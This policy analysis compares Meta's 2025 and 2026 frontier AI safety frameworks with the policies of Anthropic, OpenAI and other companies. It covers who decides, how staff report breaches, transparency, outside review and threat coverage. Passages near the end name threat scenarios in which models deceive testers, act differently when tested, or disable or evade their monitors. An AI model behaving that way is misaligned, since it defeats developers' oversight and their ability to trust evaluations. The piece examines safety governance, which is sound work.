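Meta starts by comparing the model it plans to build with similar models, both its own and other companies'. These form the model's "reference class", which Meta uses to choose tests and to notice when the model develops differently than expected. Meta then assesses the risks with company leaders and experts in fields such as engineering, product management, privacy, law and policy. Outside experts join "where appropriate".

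Before release, Meta estimates the risk that remains after mitigations (the residual risk). The relevant research or product teams review this estimate, joined "as needed" by a multidisciplinary team of reviewers. So the reviewers who always take part probably include people who built the model or want to use it, while the more detached team is optional. The leadership team then asks for more testing or information, requires more mitigations, or approves the release.

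Those options don't include rejection. This may be loose drafting, because the team could keep asking for mitigations indefinitely and the framework bars the release of high-risk models anyway. According to a footnote, "senior-level decision-makers" approve the final assessment of uplift, which separates high-risk models from moderate ones. Meta doesn't say whether they are the same people as the leadership team.

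The framework is even vaguer about development. Its strictest rule is to stop building a model, yet the decision stage covers only release. Meta says a "centralized review process" keeps senior decision-makers involved throughout, but it doesn't say who orders a pause or who can end one. It also doesn't say who approves changes to the framework. This matters because Meta may add threat scenarios while a model is paused and then reassess the model against them. In the excerpts on updating that METR quotes, Anthropic's board and G42's executive leadership committee approve changes to their companies' policies, and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer reviews changes to Microsoft's.

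### How Anthropic and OpenAI assign responsibility

METR listed ten companies under accountability in March 2025, and Meta's excerpt is the only one that doesn't identify a particular post, board or council. Among the other nine, Cohere's chief executive delegates the final say to its chief scientist, and Naver's board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. Amazon's testers must report any model that exceeds a threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel.

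The table compares Meta's 2025 framework with the Anthropic and OpenAI policies that METR quoted in December 2025.

| | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An unnamed leadership team | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group |
| How staff report a breach of the policy | No route in the framework | Anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer | Through a company policy on raising concerns |
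| What the company publishes | Model cards, research papers and guides for users | Summaries of its capability and safeguards reports, and some information on breaches | The scope and results of its tests, and its reasons for deploying |
| What outsiders check | Experts advise and help with testing where appropriate | A third party reviews compliance with the main procedures about once a year | Third parties test models and safeguards if OpenAI thinks it warranted and they are available |

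Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member whose job is to make sure the company designs and carries out its policy effectively. Having such an officer doesn't guarantee good decisions, and this one shares the decision with the chief executive, who also has to run the business. But if Anthropic skipped a required test, outsiders would know whom to ask about it, while at Meta they would first have to find out who was on the leadership team.

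The lack of a reporting route matters most when something has already gone wrong, for example if an engineer learns that a team has skipped the second round of tests to meet a launch date. Anthropic's policy specifies where the engineer can take the complaint, and OpenAI commits to tracking and investigating such reports. Meta's framework has no equivalent. Meta may have covered this elsewhere, since it wrote in 2026 that it already had a whistleblower and complaint policy. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large frontier developers to let staff report catastrophic dangers anonymously and forbids retaliation against them.

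### What can outsiders see and check?

Meta plans to keep sharing "relevant information" about how it develops and evaluates models, but it does not promise to publish a model's risk level, the evidence for it or the reasons for approving a release. Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification, and Amazon will publish information about its safety evaluations when it launches a frontier model.

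Meta's substitute is open release, which lets outsiders test what a model can do. But those tests can't show whether Meta followed its own process, which evaluations it ran before release, or whether a reviewer objected. If Meta holds a model back, outsiders may never learn that it reached the high or critical level.

Experts who help Meta test a model don't check Meta's compliance. Of the policies in the table, only Anthropic's includes a regular outside review of whether the company kept its commitments, and that review covers procedure, not whether the decisions were right. G42 promises a yearly external review of its framework, mainly to check whether the text is adequate.

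OpenAI's 2023 policy, which METR quoted in March 2025, promised independent third-party audits of its evaluations and planned safety drills at least once a year. The passages METR quoted in December include neither commitment and provide only for outside testing at OpenAI's discretion. METR kept OpenAI in the accountability row, so the row can hide a substantial weakening of commitments as well as Meta's lack of detail.

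METR says accountability covers internal governance, external scrutiny and transparency. Its two excerpts from Meta are almost entirely about internal governance. They leave out Meta's section on transparency, which would have shown Meta's position more fully but wouldn't have made it look much stronger.

### From eight elements to nine

Counting each company's appearances in METR's first table gives the totals below, which METR itself doesn't publish.

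| Company | March 2025, of 9 | December 2025, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42, Microsoft | 9 each | 9 each |
| Meta | 8 | 9 |
| Amazon | 8 | 8 |
| Magic | 7 | 7 |
| Naver | 5 | 5 |
| xAI | 5 | 6 |
| Nvidia | 3 | 5 |
| Cohere | 3 | 4 |

Meta's extra element is the timing and frequency of evaluations. METR removed xAI from that row in the same edition, so the row's total stayed at nine and shows neither change.

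To support the new entry, METR quotes pages 16 and 17 of Meta's framework, which describe Meta's two rounds of tests. Meta says it runs the first round on a "first checkpoint", an early saved version of a model.

METR seems to have changed its reading of a text that Meta left unchanged. Meta's later change log has no entry between the initial version of 3 February 2025 and the second iteration of April 2026. METR also cites the same page numbers in its March and December editions for Meta's passages on thresholds, accountability, halting, elicitation and updates, which would be unlikely if Meta had inserted much new material. METR had already quoted page 17 in March, under elicitation. An unrecorded edit is still possible, since the surviving copy is labeled "Version 1.1", but there is no other sign of one. In the introduction to the December edition, METR mentions companies' updated policies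 and the regulatory texts, but not rereading an unchanged policy.

Both of METR's readings are defensible. The element calls for concrete timelines for when and how often a company must test. Meta gives a starting point and a trigger for further tests. Elsewhere in the framework, Meta also says it "typically" repeats evaluations as a model nears or completes training, though METR doesn't quote that sentence under this element. But Meta doesn't say how far into training the first checkpoint comes, and it sets no interval for testing a model after release.

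Other companies are more exact about how often they test. Microsoft runs a first-stage assessment of its covered models at least every six months, and Naver aims to evaluate its systems every quarter. Anthropic's policy, as METR quoted it, called for a full assessment once a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. A model with six months of accumulated improvements counted as notably more capable. These rules catch a released model that becomes more dangerous because users find better ways to work with it. Meta's framework could miss such a model unless Meta chose to reassess it.

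### Which threats does the framework leave out?

A company can have all nine elements and still apply them to only a few risks. METR's table of threat models lists only cyber, chemical and biological risks for Meta, and only cyber and biological risks for G42. Six other companies include automated AI research, which METR counts among the three most common threat models, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind includes misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and Naver and xAI include loss of control.

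In the December 2025 edition, METR says that one company treats automated AI research as a form of elicitation rather than a threat model. The only excerpt under this remark is Meta's. Meta asks whether a model's research skills could make it more capable than its current test results suggest, for example at hacking. Companies that treat automated research as a threat also worry that it could speed up AI development until their oversight and safeguards can't keep up.

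Microsoft's policy rates a model as critical if it can fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human researchers and greatly speed up that research. Under Meta's 2025 framework, such a model could be at the moderate level, where the default is release, if it were no better than older models at hacking or biology. It would receive a higher rating only if Meta's testers concluded that someone could use its research skills to make a cyber or biological threat scenario achievable.

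Meta says its testing should account for deceptive models because they could make the results unreliable, but it lists no catastrophic outcome in which a model deceives or escapes its developers. Its framework defines threat modelling as working out how "threat actors" could use frontier AI, so it covers misuse but would exclude a disaster that needed no human attacker.

Meta defends the narrow scope as a way to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes instead of "theoretical risks" that its models may never pose. Limiting the framework to scenarios Meta can simulate also ties its decisions to evidence, which makes it more usable than a long list of risks nobody can test. But a risk of any size can be hard to simulate when the science is young. Meta does allow for new risk domains later, and it added one in 2026.

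### How much does the 2026 successor fix?

Under Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, the chief AI officer oversees the whole process of evaluation and mitigation, and the director of alignment and risk carries it out. Meta's change log lists naming these decision-makers among the key changes, which confirms that they were missing from the earlier framework, not just from METR's excerpts.

The new text is still unclear about who can approve a deployment. One passage lets either official do so, which would allow the director to release a model alone. Another requires the approval of the chief AI officer, the director's superior, who may also be under pressure to launch.

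Meta says it is developing a way for staff to report breaches of the framework, with the option of anonymity and protection from retaliation. Reports would go to an internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director. Including the governance team is sensible because a complaint might concern one of the other two. That team also periodically reviews Meta's risk management, and the board of directors oversees compliance.

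The second iteration's biggest change in this area is to what Meta publishes. Meta promises a "preparedness report" for each new frontier release, open or closed, with the risk assessment, test results, mitigations and reasons for the decision. It may redact trade secrets, but it will generally explain why. It will update a report after a major incident or when a closed model becomes open. Meta will also review the framework at least once a year and record its reasons for any change.

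Meta now requires a preliminary assessment before it tries out a model on a small share of its users, if the model is likely to be more capable in one of the areas of catastrophic risk. This is useful because Meta can give millions of people an experimental model without formally launching it. Meta still has no fixed schedule for retesting a model after release.

The new domain, loss of control, covers Meta losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment or to monitor the model in operation. In one threat scenario, AI development accelerates so much that new capabilities appear faster than Meta can evaluate them, so automated AI research now counts as a threat in its own right. In other scenarios, a model behaves differently in tests than in use, or it disables or evades the systems that monitor it.

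Meta starts with fairly simple checks, such as whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. If it can, Meta moves on to harder tests, including research tasks typical of a senior research engineer at the company. Meta tests whether a particular safeguard fails instead of simulating an entire catastrophe, which largely resolves its earlier difficulty with risks of this kind. It leaves radiological and nuclear risks, and AI control of physical machinery, for further study.

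Outside review remains the largest gap. Meta doesn't commit to an independent audit of its compliance, though it will describe the access it gives external evaluators and works with outside experts where it thinks this appropriate. Meta will assess its own adherence to the framework when it reviews the text, and the director and the chief AI officer, who run the process, will also confirm the updated version.

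Meta said it had evaluated Muse Spark extensively under the updated framework before deployment (Fortune, 2026). It announced the framework in the same post as its first Safety & Preparedness Report, which covered Muse Spark. Outsiders could compare the report with the framework, which they could not have done under the 2025 version, but they had no chance to comment on the updated framework before Meta applied it.
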